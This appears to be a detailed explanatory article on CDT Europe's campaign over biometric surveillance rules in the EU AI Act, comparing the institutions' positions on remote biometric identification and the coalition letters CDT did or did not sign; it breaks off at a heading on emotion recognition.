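# CDT Europe and the campaign to ban biometric surveillance in the EU AI Act

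## What biometric surveillance rules were EU lawmakers negotiating?

The AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. One of its most contested parts concerns biometric surveillance, the use of software to recognise people by their faces or bodies. Between 2021 and 2024, CDT Europe pressed EU lawmakers to stop police and migration authorities from using it to scan crowds. CDT Europe is the Brussels office of the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a Washington-based digital rights organisation, and works on privacy, government surveillance and AI. By the summer of 2023, each of the three EU institutions that make law had produced its own competing text.

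### The terms

Remote biometric identification, or RBI, means identifying people at a distance, usually without their active involvement, by comparing their faces or other bodily features with a reference database. Faces are the usual case, though a voice or a way of walking would also do. In real-time RBI, capture, comparison and identification happen without significant delay. Think of a camera above a station entrance that checks every passenger against a police watchlist and alerts an officer while the passenger is still on the stairs. Post RBI is the same comparison on recorded material after a significant delay: a detective takes last week's footage from that station and runs the faces in it through a database. The Commission foresaw that a police force might slip out of the real-time rules by holding the feed back briefly, so it counted short delays as real time. It put no number on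 "significant", and neither did Parliament. (The European Parliament (2024) printed the Commission's wording and its own side by side in the EU's Official Journal, which makes this kind of thing easy to check.)

Emotion recognition and biometric categorisation can both work without revealing anyone's name. Emotion recognition is AI that infers people's emotions or intentions from biometric data, such as software that watches a video job interview and scores the applicant for nervousness. Biometric categorisation is AI that uses the same kind of data to sort people into groups. Examples include an advertising screen that guesses viewers' age and sex, or a camera that guesses ethnic origin.

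When you unlock a phone with your face, the phone compares your face with one stored template to confirm that you are the owner. Lawyers call this verification, or one-to-one matching. Identification is one-to-many matching, in which the system searches a whole database to find out who somebody is. The Council and Parliament both excluded verification from the definition of RBI. In its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), the Council of the EU reasoned that verification probably has a minor impact on people's rights, while RBI may process the biometric data of a great many people at once. Under Parliament's text, a system still counts as RBI if the operator puts up warning notices or enrols people in advance, so a stadium could not avoid the rules by putting a sign at the gate.

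Most of the rules also depend on whether a space is publicly accessible, meaning that the public can enter it, even for a fee or subject to an age limit. Streets, shops and cinemas qualify, but homes and offices normally do not. Websites never qualify because they are not physical places.

### How the EU makes law, and the tiers of the Act

Only the Commission, the EU's executive, can propose laws. The directly elected Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, each amend the proposal, and both must then adopt the same text. *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021) describes the procedure as a mix of formal stages and informal back-room compromise. The informal part consists of the trilogues, closed negotiations in which the three institutions settle the final wording.

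Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius sort the Commission's proposal into four levels of risk:

- **Unacceptable risk.** Article 5 prohibits these practices, either outright or with exceptions.
- **High risk.** The Act allows these systems, but only if they meet requirements on matters such as risk management, data quality and documentation. They also have to pass a conformity assessment, a check of legal compliance before they reach the market. A list in Annex III names most of the uses that matter here.
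- **Limited risk.** The main duty is transparency, for instance telling people that a system is analysing them.
- **Minimal risk.** Public authorities merely encourage voluntary codes of conduct.

Some duties fall on the provider, who supplies the system, and others on the deployer, the body that uses it, such as a police force. (The Commission's word for the deployer was "user".)

The same technology can fall into different tiers depending on who uses it and where. Most of the fight over facial recognition was about which uses to prohibit under Article 5 and which to classify as high-risk under Annex III. Police can still use a high-risk system if they complete the required paperwork.

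The three opening positions compare as follows.

| | Commission, April 2021 | Council, December 2022 | Parliament, June 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Real-time RBI in publicly accessible spaces | Ban for police, with three groups of exceptions | Ban for police, with wider exceptions | Ban for everyone, no exceptions |
| Post RBI | High-risk | High-risk | Ban on analysing footage of publicly accessible spaces, except for police with a judge's prior approval and a specific serious crime to solve |
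| Border control areas | No special rule | Not publicly accessible, so outside the real-time ban | No special rule in the ban |
| Emotion recognition | Transparency duty; high-risk for police and migration authorities | Much the same as the Commission | Ban in policing, border management, workplaces and education; high-risk list elsewhere |
| Biometric categorisation | Transparency duty | Transparency duty | Ban for sensitive or protected traits; high-risk list otherwise |

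### The Commission's proposal: a ban on some police use

It was unclear beforehand whether the Commission would ban anything. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius recount that members of the expert group the Commission set up in 2018 described industry pressure to drop the term "red lines" from their recommendations. A leaked draft of the Commission's later White Paper on AI contained a moratorium on facial recognition, but the published version omitted it.

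The Commission's proposal of 21 April 2021 would have banned police from using real-time RBI in publicly accessible spaces, with three groups of exceptions. Police could still use it to search for specific potential victims of crime, including missing children; to prevent a specific and imminent threat to life or physical safety, or a terrorist attack; and to find, identify or prosecute suspects. The suspected offence had to be one of the 32 listed for the European arrest warrant and carry a maximum sentence of at least three years in the country concerned.

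Two procedural conditions narrowed the exceptions. Police needed authorisation from a judge or an independent administrative authority before each use, although in urgent cases they could request it during or after the operation. The exceptions also applied only in member states that passed a law permitting them and specifying the purposes and offences. Without such a law, a country would have had a full ban on live police scanning.

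The ban was also narrow. It covered the use of live facial recognition but not its sale, so European companies could keep selling it. It applied only to law enforcement. A supermarket scanning customers for known shoplifters, or a public authority acting for a purpose other than policing, remained subject to ordinary data protection law. The ban also did not cover post RBI, so police could search recorded footage for a suspect, and Article 5 would not have required them to get a judge's approval first. Annex III classified post RBI as high-risk, which made it subject to the obligations for high-risk systems.

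Emotion recognition and biometric categorisation faced lighter rules. The opening article of the European Commission's *Harmonised rules on Artificial Intelligence (Artificial Intelligence Act)* (2021) put both under transparency rules. Annex III was stricter when police or migration authorities used systems to detect a person's emotional state, and listed those systems as high-risk.

### The Council's general approach: more exceptions, and no ban at the border

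Ministers adopted the general approach, the Council's negotiating position, on 6 December 2022. It kept the Commission's structure but loosened the restrictions. The Council of the EU's *General Approach on AI Act* (2022), a press release from the same day, describes the change to the real-time ban as a clarification of when police use is "strictly necessary", which understates it. According to Ceraulo and Reis (2023), in *CDT Europe's AI Bulletin*, the Council added threats to critical infrastructure and to people's health as grounds for live scanning, and allowed it for investigating any offence that carries a sentence of at least five years. The Council also kept the three-year threshold for the 32 listed offences, so its text covered many more crimes than the Commission's proposal.

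Ceraulo and Reis were writing for an organisation that had taken a side in the argument, but two other changes are clear from the Council of the EU's own text, one of which concerns borders. The Council listed prisons and border control areas as places that are not publicly accessible, so the ban, which applies only in publicly accessible spaces, would not have covered them. According to the same passage, an airport can contain both kinds of area, so the ban would presumably have covered the check-in hall but not the passport queue.

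The other concerns identity checks. If police, border or asylum officers stop someone who refuses to give a name or cannot prove it, they could look that person up in an information system without the prior authorisation the Act requires for live scanning. The Council's example is a person who cannot say who they are because of an accident or a medical condition. This differs from scanning a crowd because the officer is dealing with one person face to face, and it is probably the easiest of the Council's additions to defend.

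The Council also excluded AI used for national security from the Act, whether a public body or a private company runs it. The Act would still cover a system used for both national security and ordinary policing when it was used for policing. Police and migration authorities would be exempt from some of the obligations for the high-risk systems that remained covered. Ceraulo and Reis list a full exemption from registering these systems in the public EU database, and a power for police to use a system in exceptional circumstances without a conformity assessment or a judge's approval. CDT Europe objected to much of this.

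The Council did not propose banning emotion recognition or biometric categorisation. It put new emphasis on the deployer's duty to tell people when they are exposed to an emotion recognition system.

### Parliament's position: a full real-time ban and a near-ban on recordings

Parliament instead deleted all three groups of exceptions to the real-time ban, along with the authorisation procedure that supported them. It also struck out the words "for the purpose of law enforcement", which extended the ban from police to everybody, so a supermarket looking for shoplifters would also have had to switch its system off. Parliament's reasons, given in the recitals (the law's explanatory preamble), included the worry that live scanning gives whoever operates it "a position of uncontrollable power" and the risk that inaccurate systems produce discriminatory results by age, ethnicity, sex or disability.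 Like the Commission's version, this ban covered use but not sale.

The summary in CDT Europe's bulletin misstates Parliament's rule on post RBI. Ceraulo and Reis wrote that the only exceptions to the ban were uses that a judge had approved in advance or uses in the investigation of a serious crime. If either condition were enough, a judge could approve a search of recorded footage over a stolen bicycle, and police investigating a serious crime could search footage without a judge's approval.

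Under the text that the European Parliament adopted, a deployer needs prior judicial authorisation, and the search must also be strictly necessary, targeted, for law enforcement, and connected to a specific serious offence that has already taken place. The matching recital also requires both a judge's approval and a serious crime, so the combination was deliberate. Parliament defined "serious" by reference to Article 83(1) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which lists areas of crime such as terrorism, human trafficking, drug trafficking and organised crime, but not murder as such. The text can fairly be called a "near-ban", because private companies could not use the exception and police could not use it to search recordings without a link to a specific offence.

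Parliament wanted to ban emotion recognition in four fields: law enforcement, border management, the workplace and education. Biometric Update's *EU Parliament approves AI Act amid heated biometrics debates* incorrectly reported a full ban. Other uses, such as a shop reading its customers' moods, would have been classed as high-risk instead. Parliament justified the ban mostly on scientific grounds, arguing that people do not express a given emotion through one common set of physical signs, and that expressions vary across cultures and situations, and even within one person. It also widened the definition of emotion recognition to cover inferences about thoughts and states of mind, as well as signals such as pulse or keystrokes that may not identify anyone.

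In line with its ban on detecting emotional states, Parliament removed the practice from the high-risk list for police and migration authorities, but it kept "polygraphs and similar tools" on that list wherever other law permits them. It is not clear from the text how AI lie detectors differ from emotion recognition.

Parliament banned systems that categorise people by sensitive or protected characteristics, or that infer those characteristics, which include race, religion, political orientation, sexual orientation, disability and migration status. The only exemption was for approved therapeutic uses with the person's specific informed consent. Parliament also banned building facial recognition databases by untargeted scraping of images from the internet or CCTV. This ban is relevant to RBI because RBI identifies people by searching a database.

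Parliament did not adopt the Council's exclusion of border control areas, and it added to the high-risk list the systems that authorities use in border management to detect, recognise or identify people. Before using a high-risk system, a deployer would also have to complete a fundamental rights impact assessment, describing in writing whom the system may affect, what it may do to their rights and how the deployer will reduce the harm. Both Parliament and the Council had narrowed the high-risk category. Under Parliament's text, a system on the list counted as high-risk only if it posed a significant risk of harm. Under the Council's, it did not count if its output was "purely accessory" to the decision.

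The real-time ban was the part of Parliament's position most at risk. In the debate on 13 June 2023, the European People's Party (EPP), the main centre-right group, wanted exceptions. The Socialists and Democrats, Renew Europe, the Greens and The Left opposed them, according to Agence Europe's *On eve of European Parliament vote on ‘AI Act’*. The argument for exceptions, which the Commission and Council had already accepted, was that police could use the technology to protect children, catch criminals and prevent terrorism. The EPP's attempt failed. The next day Parliament adopted its position by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions. That vote covered the whole package, so it is little evidence of how many members supported the real-time ban. Ceraulo and Reis thought the agreement behind the ban was tenuous, and expected the Council to push for carve-outs for police. The trilogues began on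 the evening of the vote, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act, MEPs adopt their position*.

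## What did CDT Europe ask for on facial recognition, and why?

CDT Europe wanted the AI Act to ban police from scanning crowds, live or on recordings, and to allow a search for one suspect's face only under strict conditions. It argued this most fully in February 2023, two months after the Council settled its position and four months before Parliament did. In a short briefing paper, *The Human Rights Risks of Facial Recognition AI Tech in Policing* (2023), it urged members of the European Parliament (MEPs) to distinguish between scanning everybody and looking up one chosen person, rather than between live and recorded footage as the Commission had done.

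### The position before 2023

In June 2020, CDT responded to the Commission's public consultation on its White Paper on AI. In *Center for Democracy & Technology’s Response to the European Commission Consultation* (2020), it argued that human rights law and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) would already rule out many uses of biometric surveillance in public if authorities enforced them properly. Governments may interfere with rights only where this is necessary and proportionate, and CDT thought that checking the identity of "every person within the camera's range" could not pass that test. Operators could not rely on consent either, because walking past a warning sign into a public square is not consent. CDT therefore at first asked the Commission for guidelines stating that remote biometric identification (RBI) in public spaces was incompatible with European law, rather than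 for a new ban. It acknowledged, however, that member states were deploying such systems despite the existing law.

By May 2021 the request was more cautious. The Council of Europe, a human rights body separate from the EU, was consulting on a legal framework for AI. CDT Europe (2021) suggested that governments consider a moratorium on police facial recognition until they had robust safeguards. It cited Russia, where the authorities had used the technology to identify and arrest protesters. The questionnaire also included the statement that the law should prohibit facial recognition in public spaces, and the Council of Europe's *Compilation of responses to the Multi-Stakeholder Consultation* (2021) records CDT's answer as "I rather agree". CDT fully agreed with the next two statements, so the hesitation looks deliberate. Perhaps CDT hesitated because the statement didn't distinguish between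 uses of the technology.

CDT Europe also responded to the Commission's proposal in *CDT Europe's Submission on the Ethical and Legal Requirements in the European Commission's AI Act* (2021). It later said it had welcomed the proposal but objected to the lack of a rights-based approach and to the breadth of the police exceptions.

None of this yet distinguished scanning crowds from searching for one person. When CDT Europe introduced that distinction in 2023, it linked to an August 2022 post by CDT's Jake Laperruque on limiting face recognition surveillance, so the idea probably came from CDT in Washington.

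### Why CDT Europe rejected the real-time line

CDT Europe called the distinction between real-time and post use "arbitrary". Police could film a crowd, store the faces and run them through a database later, and the people in the crowd would still lose their anonymity. The Commission's ban would have covered a search made after a short delay, but not one made the next morning.

"Arbitrary" is a little strong for the distinction between live scanning and scanning recordings. The Commission said it treated live scanning as worse because it has an immediate effect and leaves little time to check or correct a match, which matters to somebody whom an officer stops at a station because of a false alert. But CDT Europe was mainly concerned with the state learning which demonstrations people attend, and that harm is the same whether or not the scanning is live. Recordings may even make it worse,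 because police can go back over months of them.

CDT Europe also objected to the distinction between public and private places, because the ban did not cover live police scans in homes or offices. This is the weakest part of its argument, as it gave no example of such a scan.

CDT Europe defines untargeted scanning as checking every face in a video feed or recording against a watchlist or database. In targeted scanning, a human picks out one person and runs that person's face against a database to identify them. Neither definition depends on timing, so scanning everyone who passed a security camera yesterday is as untargeted as scanning them live. CDT later kept to this view. In *Transparency and Policy Recommendations for Federal Law Enforcement Use of Facial Recognition* (2024), a submission to the US Justice and Homeland Security departments, its Washington office refused to use the label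 "real-time" because scans run hours or days later create "near identical risks".

CDT Europe said untargeted scanning would make it easy, for example, to list everyone at a protest, catalogue the people who attend a service at a mosque, and look for undocumented migrants outside hospitals and schools. Irregular migrants often already avoid healthcare because they fear the authorities, so a camera at the hospital door could keep sick people away even if it never led to an arrest.

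CDT Europe also worried about whom the police would stop. It cited a 2021 study by the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency, which found that police in some member states had stopped almost half the people in certain minority groups. It also cited evidence that some algorithms misidentify Black and Asian people 100 times as often as white men, and a mistaken arrest after the British police used facial recognition at the Notting Hill Carnival in 2017. According to CDT, 81 to 96 percent of the alerts in several British pilots were wrong.

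Even a system with a small error rate can produce figures like these, because most people in a crowd are not on the watchlist. Suppose a camera scans 50,000 people and wrongly matches one in every thousand, producing about 50 false alerts. If five wanted people are in the crowd and the system catches all of them, 50 of the 55 alerts are still wrong, or 91 percent.

The British figures come from 2019 press reports, and an argument based on errors weakens as the software improves. But CDT Europe also argued that even an unbiased system would perpetuate existing disparities in policing. In 2024, CDT's Washington office went further, saying it would oppose untargeted scanning no matter how accurate it became.

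### One protest, three scans

Imagine that 10,000 people march through a capital on a Saturday, and one of them throws a brick that badly injures a police officer.

CDT Europe considers it untargeted scanning, and thinks it should be illegal, when police scan marchers live and compare each face with a watchlist. The Commission's draft also banned this, with exceptions. If the police were looking for a particular suspect in a serious crime on the Commission's list, and national law allowed it, they could ask for authorisation to scan everybody.

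The Commission and CDT Europe used the word "targeted" differently. The Commission's draft allowed a "targeted search for specific potential victims of crime", meaning that the police had a particular person in mind. The phrase appears in *Europe Artificial Intelligence Act must protect freedom of expression and privacy*, a critique by the free-expression group ARTICLE 19. CDT Europe applied the word to the faces that the software processes. If police scan 10,000 marchers to find one missing child, the search is targeted in the Commission's sense but untargeted in CDT Europe's. The trade publication Biometric Update's *Recommendations on remote biometric identification from CDT Europe* confused the two senses when it reported that the organisation wanted to block "targeted scanning of crowds", which is close to a contradiction in CDT Europe's terms.

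Suppose the police do nothing on Saturday, but on Sunday they run the whole recording through a database of identity photographs and print a list of who was there. By CDT Europe's reasoning, this should also be illegal, because nothing important has changed. The Commission's draft classed it as post RBI, a high-risk use that the police could carry out without needing a judge's approval under Article 5. Amnesty International's *EUROPE* (2021) pointed out the same gap the week the proposal appeared.

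Finally, suppose a detective finds the frame that shows someone throwing the brick, crops that person's face and searches for it in the same database. CDT Europe would call this targeted scanning and allow it under certain conditions, at least once those conditions were in the law. It thought the Commission's draft didn't mention such searches but implied that they were high-risk. Searching for a face from a recording might also count as post RBI, which would make it high-risk too.

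So the Commission's draft put Sunday's two searches in the same tier, although one identifies thousands of people who did nothing wrong and the other identifies a suspect. This is the best argument for CDT Europe's scheme, and it is sound whatever one thinks of live scanning.

But suppose the detective already knows who threw the brick and wants to find out where the suspect went afterwards. The software must check every face on the city's cameras against the suspect's photograph. That is an untargeted scan with a watchlist of one, so CDT Europe's definitions seem to forbid it, even on recordings and with a judge's approval. The briefing paper does not discuss this case.

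### The conditions for searching one face

CDT Europe did not think the draft's obligations for high-risk systems would protect people from abusive searches. Most of those obligations fell on the company that builds the system, and very few on the police force that uses it. An outside body would assess facial recognition systems before they reached the market, but it would assess them against industry standards. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC were to write those standards, and public-interest groups find it hard to take part in writing them.

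CDT Europe therefore asked for conditions on the search itself, starting with prior authorisation by a court. Without this authorisation, police could easily get around the distinction between targeted and untargeted searches. An officer could take 300 faces from footage of a march and search for them one at a time, and each search would count as targeted. CDT Europe recognised that police could also misuse a single search, for instance to identify the person leading a protest.

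The judge would have to be satisfied that the police had good reasons to believe that this person had committed a serious crime listed in the Act. CDT Europe derived this condition from the presumption of innocence, and complained that neither the Commission's draft nor the Council's required the police to show such a link. The complaint was not quite fair for live scanning, because the Commission's draft required the authority to see objective evidence or clear indications that the scan was necessary for a permitted purpose, such as finding a suspect. It was sound for searches of recordings, which needed no authorisation. Taken literally, CDT Europe's condition would also stop the police from using facial recognition to identify a witness, or an unconscious person with no papers.

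CDT Europe also wanted a rule that a match should never be the only basis for an arrest. Facial recognition software looks for similar faces, and a large database may well contain a stranger who resembles the suspect.

The last condition was disclosure. The police would have to tell suspects that they had used the technology, and give the defence:

- the type of algorithm and its settings
- the photograph that they searched with, and any changes they made to it
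- the other matches that came back, and whether anyone investigated them

The settings matter because they include how similar two faces must be before the system reports a possible match. A low threshold returns more names, including more wrong ones. A defence lawyer who learns that her client was third on the list, and that nobody investigated the first two, can raise that in court.

### The case for police exceptions

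The governments' best argument is that live scanning can alert the police while there is still time to act. If a child disappears in a railway station, or the police believe that an attacker is on the way to a concert, an alert at the entrance is far more useful than a match in the footage the next day. Supporters could add that the draft already placed conditions on live scanning.

Some governments wanted to allow much more than this. In May 2023 France's Constitutional Court upheld a law for the Paris Olympics that allowed algorithmic video surveillance of public spaces until March 2025. The law covers software that analyses video of crowds, which need not involve matching anyone's face. Ceraulo and Reis reported that the court accepted preventing breaches of public order as a sufficient aim. In the trilogues that autumn, France and other member states sought an exemption for national security,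 according to Akin Gump's *Differing Views on Prohibiting Biometric Surveillance in the EU AI Act* (2023).

CDT Europe replied mainly that the exceptions were broad enough to "effectively swallow the rule". The draft let the police start a live scan without authorisation in urgent cases but did not define urgency. The Council added all offences with a sentence of at least five years, which would make the rule depend on national criminal codes. The same conduct could then justify a live scan in one country but not in its neighbour.

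These are good objections to loose drafting, and a government could meet most of them by drafting more tightly. They do not show that a narrow exception for missing children would be wrong. CDT came closer to addressing that question in 2020, when it accepted that biometric surveillance might bring some benefits in "resource efficiency" but said that the violation of rights outweighed them. But "resource efficiency" understates the police case, because when a child is missing, the police gain time, and the child's life may depend on it.

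The two sides were partly arguing about different uses of facial recognition. Police use targeted scanning to identify an unknown face. CDT, writing about the United States, said this was the most common police use of facial recognition, so a ban on untargeted scanning might hinder the police less than they feared. But the exceptions were largely for situations in which the police know who they are looking for and need to find that person. A targeted scan cannot do that, and CDT Europe offered no alternative. Its position depends on the belief that no search for one person can justify checking everybody else. That belief is coherent and many people hold it, but in the briefing paper CDT Europe never defends it against the hardest case.

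### What the paper left unclear

In the body of the paper, CDT Europe defined untargeted scanning to include scans of recordings and said the Act should prohibit police from using it. In the recommendations at the end, it asked MEPs to push for a narrower ban, covering only untargeted scanning that is "real-time" and in "publicly accessible spaces". That wording restores both distinctions that CDT Europe had just rejected, and it would leave Sunday's scan of the whole march legal.

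The recommendation is also oddly redundant. CDT Europe had claimed that a targeted scan in real time is "not technically possible", because a person first has to choose the face. The closest example it gave was an officer who photographs a suspect in the street and gets a result almost at once. If the claim is right, all real-time scanning is untargeted, and the recommendation is the Commission's ban without the exceptions.

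CDT Europe also asked lawmakers to define "remote" so that the ban would clearly apply to generalised scanning, but this would not have closed the gap, because the ban covered only real-time use. On the definition, it linked to *Remote biometric identification* (2023), a guide by the network European Digital Rights (EDRi). It was somewhat encouraged by the Council's preamble, which described RBI systems as "typically" scanning several people at once. CDT Europe wanted MEPs to vote for amendments already before them that would delete the police exceptions, and this is the most likely explanation for the narrow wording.

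The paper is also unclear on whether the police should stop targeted searches for now. Near the beginning, CDT Europe noted that CDT had "generally called for" moratoriums on them until safeguards were in place. In its recommendations, CDT Europe asked only that targeted searches comply with the rule of law, data protection law and criminal procedure, and did not mention a moratorium. The two positions are compatible if the Act itself supplied the safeguards, because the moratorium would then end when the law took effect. If the Act lacked them, as CDT Europe feared it would, a police force already running such searches would have to stop under the moratorium but could continue under the recommendations.

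The June 2023 bulletin was firmer on both points. Ceraulo and Reis called on the Council to ban untargeted facial recognition by police and migration authorities, and did not limit the ban to real-time use. They also asked for moratoriums on targeted use by police until robust safeguards existed, but did not explain why they left out migration authorities.

By the end of August, CDT Europe had published a new briefing that again left out the moratorium. Reis and Ceraulo (2023), in *EU Tech Policy Brief*, summarised it as calling for a ban on mass surveillance through "indiscriminate and arbitrary" uses of biometrics, while allowing other uses case by case under heavy regulation, with transparency, oversight and redress. Biometric Update's *Rights group says EU biometric surveillance still under debate* gave border crossings as an example of a use that CDT Europe would regulate.

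With the trilogues under way, it was presumably easier to ask the Council to regulate searches that police forces already relied on than to halt them. The new wording of the ban was less of an improvement. Deciding whether a scan is "indiscriminate and arbitrary" takes judgement, whereas whether it is untargeted is a factual question about whose faces the software checks. Any government that scanned a crowd for one missing child, with a judge's approval, would say that the scan was neither indiscriminate nor arbitrary.

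## Which joint demands did CDT Europe sign, and where did it differ?

Between November 2021 and December 2023, coalitions of campaign groups sent EU lawmakers joint statements about the AI Act, seven of which dealt with biometrics. EDRi and Access Now, an international digital rights organisation, signed all seven. CDT signed two of them, a statement on migration in December 2022 and a letter of 8 December 2023, sent during the last trilogue. It signed none of the four that demanded a complete ban on remote biometric identification (RBI) in public places. CDT Europe had argued for something narrower, which may be why CDT's name is missing from those four, but the lists of signatories don't include reasons.

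### The letters and the names on them

The coalition set out its basic demands on 30 November 2021, in a text that appears in Amnesty International's *An EU Artificial Intelligence Act for Fundamental Rights* (2021). It wanted to extend the Commission's ban on live police scanning to all actors and to post RBI, and to delete the exceptions. It also wanted to stop companies from selling RBI systems if they could reasonably foresee that buyers would use them in prohibited ways.

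The number of signatories depends on the copy. The statement itself gives 114 and Statewatch's *EU*, a news item from the civil liberties monitoring group, gives 115, while the numbered list on Amnesty's copy runs to 120. Human Rights Watch is on Amnesty's list but not on Statewatch's, so presumably some groups signed late. CDT is on neither. (The Center for AI and Digital Policy, which signed several of these letters, is a different organisation.)

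In May 2022 the Reclaim Your Face campaign, which over 70,000 EU citizens supported, asked MEPs for the same three changes to the RBI ban. In its letter, reproduced in Statewatch's *EU* (2022), the campaign assured them that people could still unlock a phone or use a passport gate with their face. CDT did not sign, but CDT Europe linked to the campaign's website in its February 2023 briefing paper and referred there to its "civil society partners".

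The December 2022 statement concerned "people on the move", meaning migrants, asylum seekers and refugees. Access Now's *Joint statement* lists "Centre for Democracy & Technology, International" as signatory 33, which doesn't show whether CDT's Brussels or Washington office signed. But CDT Europe linked to the statement two months later, when it asked MEPs to reject exemptions that would hurt migrants, so it is fair to say it supported the statement's demands.

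The signatories wanted to ban RBI at borders and in and around detention facilities. They feared that states would scan border areas to deter people from coming, which would stop them from claiming asylum. For devices that check one person at a time, such as mobile fingerprint scanners, they asked only for high-risk status, even though they thought such checks encouraged racial profiling. CDT Europe made a similar distinction between scanning everybody and looking up one person.

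CDT did not sign three joint appeals made during the trilogues in 2023. In the first, which has the best-known wording, the coalition called for a full ban on real-time and post RBI in publicly accessible spaces "by all actors, without exception". Human Rights Watch's *EU Artificial Intelligence Regulation Should Protect People's Rights* (2023) dates it to 12 July 2023, and Amnesty International's *EU Trilogues* gives the text and signatories. A September statement on police technology, published in Amnesty International's *EU policymakers*, repeated the demand and applied it explicitly to border areas and the surroundings of migration detention centres. In October, twelve groups urged Parliament's two negotiators, Brando Benifei and Dragoş Tudorache, not to give up Parliament's bans, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU* (2023).

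CDT Europe did sign the last letter, EDRi's *Open letter to EU AI Act negotiators* (2023), as "Centre for Democracy & Technology, Europe". The letter accuses the member states of "extremist demands" on police AI and of trying to legalise mass biometric surveillance in public spaces. According to Amnesty International's *NGOs and experts warn AI Act negotiators* (2023), the letter went to all three institutions. It defends Parliament's prohibitions but never asks for a ban that applies to all actors without exception. Parliament's text let police search recordings with a judge's approval, so an organisation could sign the letter and still accept some such searches.

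| Date | Subject | Drafted by | Names on the published list | CDT listed? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30 November 2021 | Fundamental rights in the Act | EDRi, Access Now and eight others | 120 | No |
| 10 May 2022 | Biometric mass surveillance | No drafter named; sent by Reclaim Your Face | 53 organisations, 3 individuals | No |
| December 2022 | People on the move | Access Now, EDRi, the migrants' rights network PICUM and the Refugee Law Lab | 165 organisations, 30 individuals | Yes, as "International" |
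| 12 July 2023 | Trilogues | EDRi, Access Now and eleven others | 150 | No |
| September 2023 | Police technology | No drafter named | 115 organisations and individuals | No |
| October 2023 | Letter to Parliament's negotiators | No drafter named | 12 | No |
| 8 December 2023 | Final trilogue | No drafter named | 70 organisations, 34 individuals | Yes, as "Europe" |

(A few names appear twice on the longer lists, so the real totals are slightly lower.)

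A group may not sign a letter because it disagrees, but it may also have missed the deadline, have a small staff, or prefer to write its own briefing. CDT also did not sign Access Now's *Joint statement*, which had more than a hundred signatories and did not concern biometrics. The statement opposed the loophole that would let developers decide for themselves whether their systems were high-risk.

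CDT Europe's absence from the November 2021 statement may reflect a real difference in position. A footnote to the statement calls it a "baseline agreement" and notes that some signatories had more specific and extensive positions. CDT Europe's published position on RBI was in some respects below that baseline, so signing would have committed it to demands it was not making itself. This explanation fits the pattern of signatures, but CDT Europe did not give its reasons in its briefing paper or its summer bulletins.

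### A total ban, or a ban on scanning everybody

EDRi made the fullest case for a total ban in its January 2023 guide to RBI, which Ella Jakubowska wrote and two Access Now staff helped to edit. EDRi thought "many-to-many" described RBI more accurately than "one-to-many", because the cameras have to scan everyone who passes even if the police are looking for only one person. It concluded that nobody can aim RBI at a single individual.

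This is CDT Europe's objection to untargeted scanning in different words, but the two organisations differ on what else the ban should cover.

EDRi's test is whether a system is remote, which it defined by a combination of distance and knowledge. A system is remote if it can scan several people in its field of view, so some of them might not know they are being scanned. If a traveller registers her face at home and later uses it at an airport kiosk, the system is not remote, because the kiosk scans only the person standing at it. Ceiling cameras that flag anybody at the airport who hasn't registered are remote, because they scan everyone. EDRi also counted running facial recognition on a video of a protest as remote.

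#### Searches for one face

CDT Europe would let a detective search a police database for the face of a marcher who threw a brick, if a court approved. It is hard to tell whether EDRi would count this search as post RBI. The suspect never presented himself to the camera, and the picture comes from a video of a protest, which both suggest that it is. But the software processes only one person's face, which EDRi treated as a sign of non-remote identification. If the search is post RBI, no judge could authorise it under a ban without exceptions. If it isn't, it would probably be classed as high-risk, and the police could run it without the court order that CDT Europe wanted.

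EDRi's guide doesn't settle this, and it matters more than most of the borderline cases because police forces already make such searches routinely. CDT Europe had developed its position further, working out what a judge should check and what the defence should be told.

But the coalition has a strong argument against exceptions for live scanning. EDRi compared any exception to "drilling a hole in a bucket". A police force that wants to find missing children by live facial recognition needs the cameras, software and watchlists before any child goes missing. Once they are in place, only the list of permitted purposes has to grow before police can use them for something else. The Council had just shown how easily such a list grows when it widened the Commission's exceptions.

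Like the campaign, CDT Europe rejected exceptions for live scanning, even to let police scan a station for one missing child. They therefore differed less on this point than the slogan "without exception" suggests.

#### Recordings

EDRi and CDT Europe used almost the same reasoning about post RBI, which identifies people in recordings. EDRi pointed out that police use it far more often than live scanning, and that with months of recordings they could find out which journalists met which sources, or who visited a clinic for reproductive healthcare. CDT Europe made the same kind of argument about protests. The coalition always wrote "real-time and post" into its demand, but CDT Europe's closing recommendation left out recordings.

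#### Private companies

CDT Europe and EDRi differed most clearly over bodies other than police and migration authorities. EDRi wanted the ban to bind local councils, supermarkets, shopping centres and universities. CDT Europe's 2023 briefing paper and bulletins contain no such demand.

A ban that covered only scanning by police might be easy to get around. The day before the November 2021 statement, Statewatch reported that interior ministries wanted private companies to be able to run RBI systems on behalf of the police. EDRi proposed prohibiting police from using private facial recognition databases, which would be another way around such a ban.

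Concentrating on the state is defensible, although CDT Europe did not make the case for it in these documents. A supermarket can throw people out, but the police can lock them up and a migration authority can deport them. The GDPR also forbids companies to process biometric data unless an exception applies, whereas EDRi conceded that the separate EU directive on police data contains no clear prohibition. In May 2023 Spain's data protection authority fined the organiser of the Mobile World Congress, a technology fair in Barcelona, about $220,000 over a facial recognition system for admitting visitors, as Biometric Update reported. Existing law can therefore work against companies, though slowly. EDRi complained that the authorities were always "chasing after" systems already in use, and a fine imposed after the fair had closed doesn't really answer that complaint.

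EDRi also wanted to ban the sale of RBI systems that "are or may be used" in publicly accessible spaces or online. This goes much further than the November 2021 wording about foreseeable misuse. Much face-matching software can run on pictures from a street camera, so a court that read "may be used" literally could ban products that EDRi meant to leave legal. Covering sales is sensible, but the earlier wording was better.

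#### Borders

CDT Europe and the coalition agreed most closely on borders. Both objected to the Council's exemption for border control areas, and Ceraulo and Reis wanted the ban on untargeted scanning to apply to migration authorities too.

CDT Europe's August 2023 briefing is harder to reconcile with the statement on people on the move. Biometric Update summarised the briefing as allowing regulated biometric surveillance at border crossings. If that meant an officer or a gate checking one traveller's face, there is no conflict, because the coalition didn't propose to ban such checks either. If it meant cameras scanning the whole queue, CDT Europe had retreated from a demand that CDT had signed eight months earlier. The first reading seems more likely, but the summary is too vague to be sure.

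### Emotion recognition and biometric categorisation

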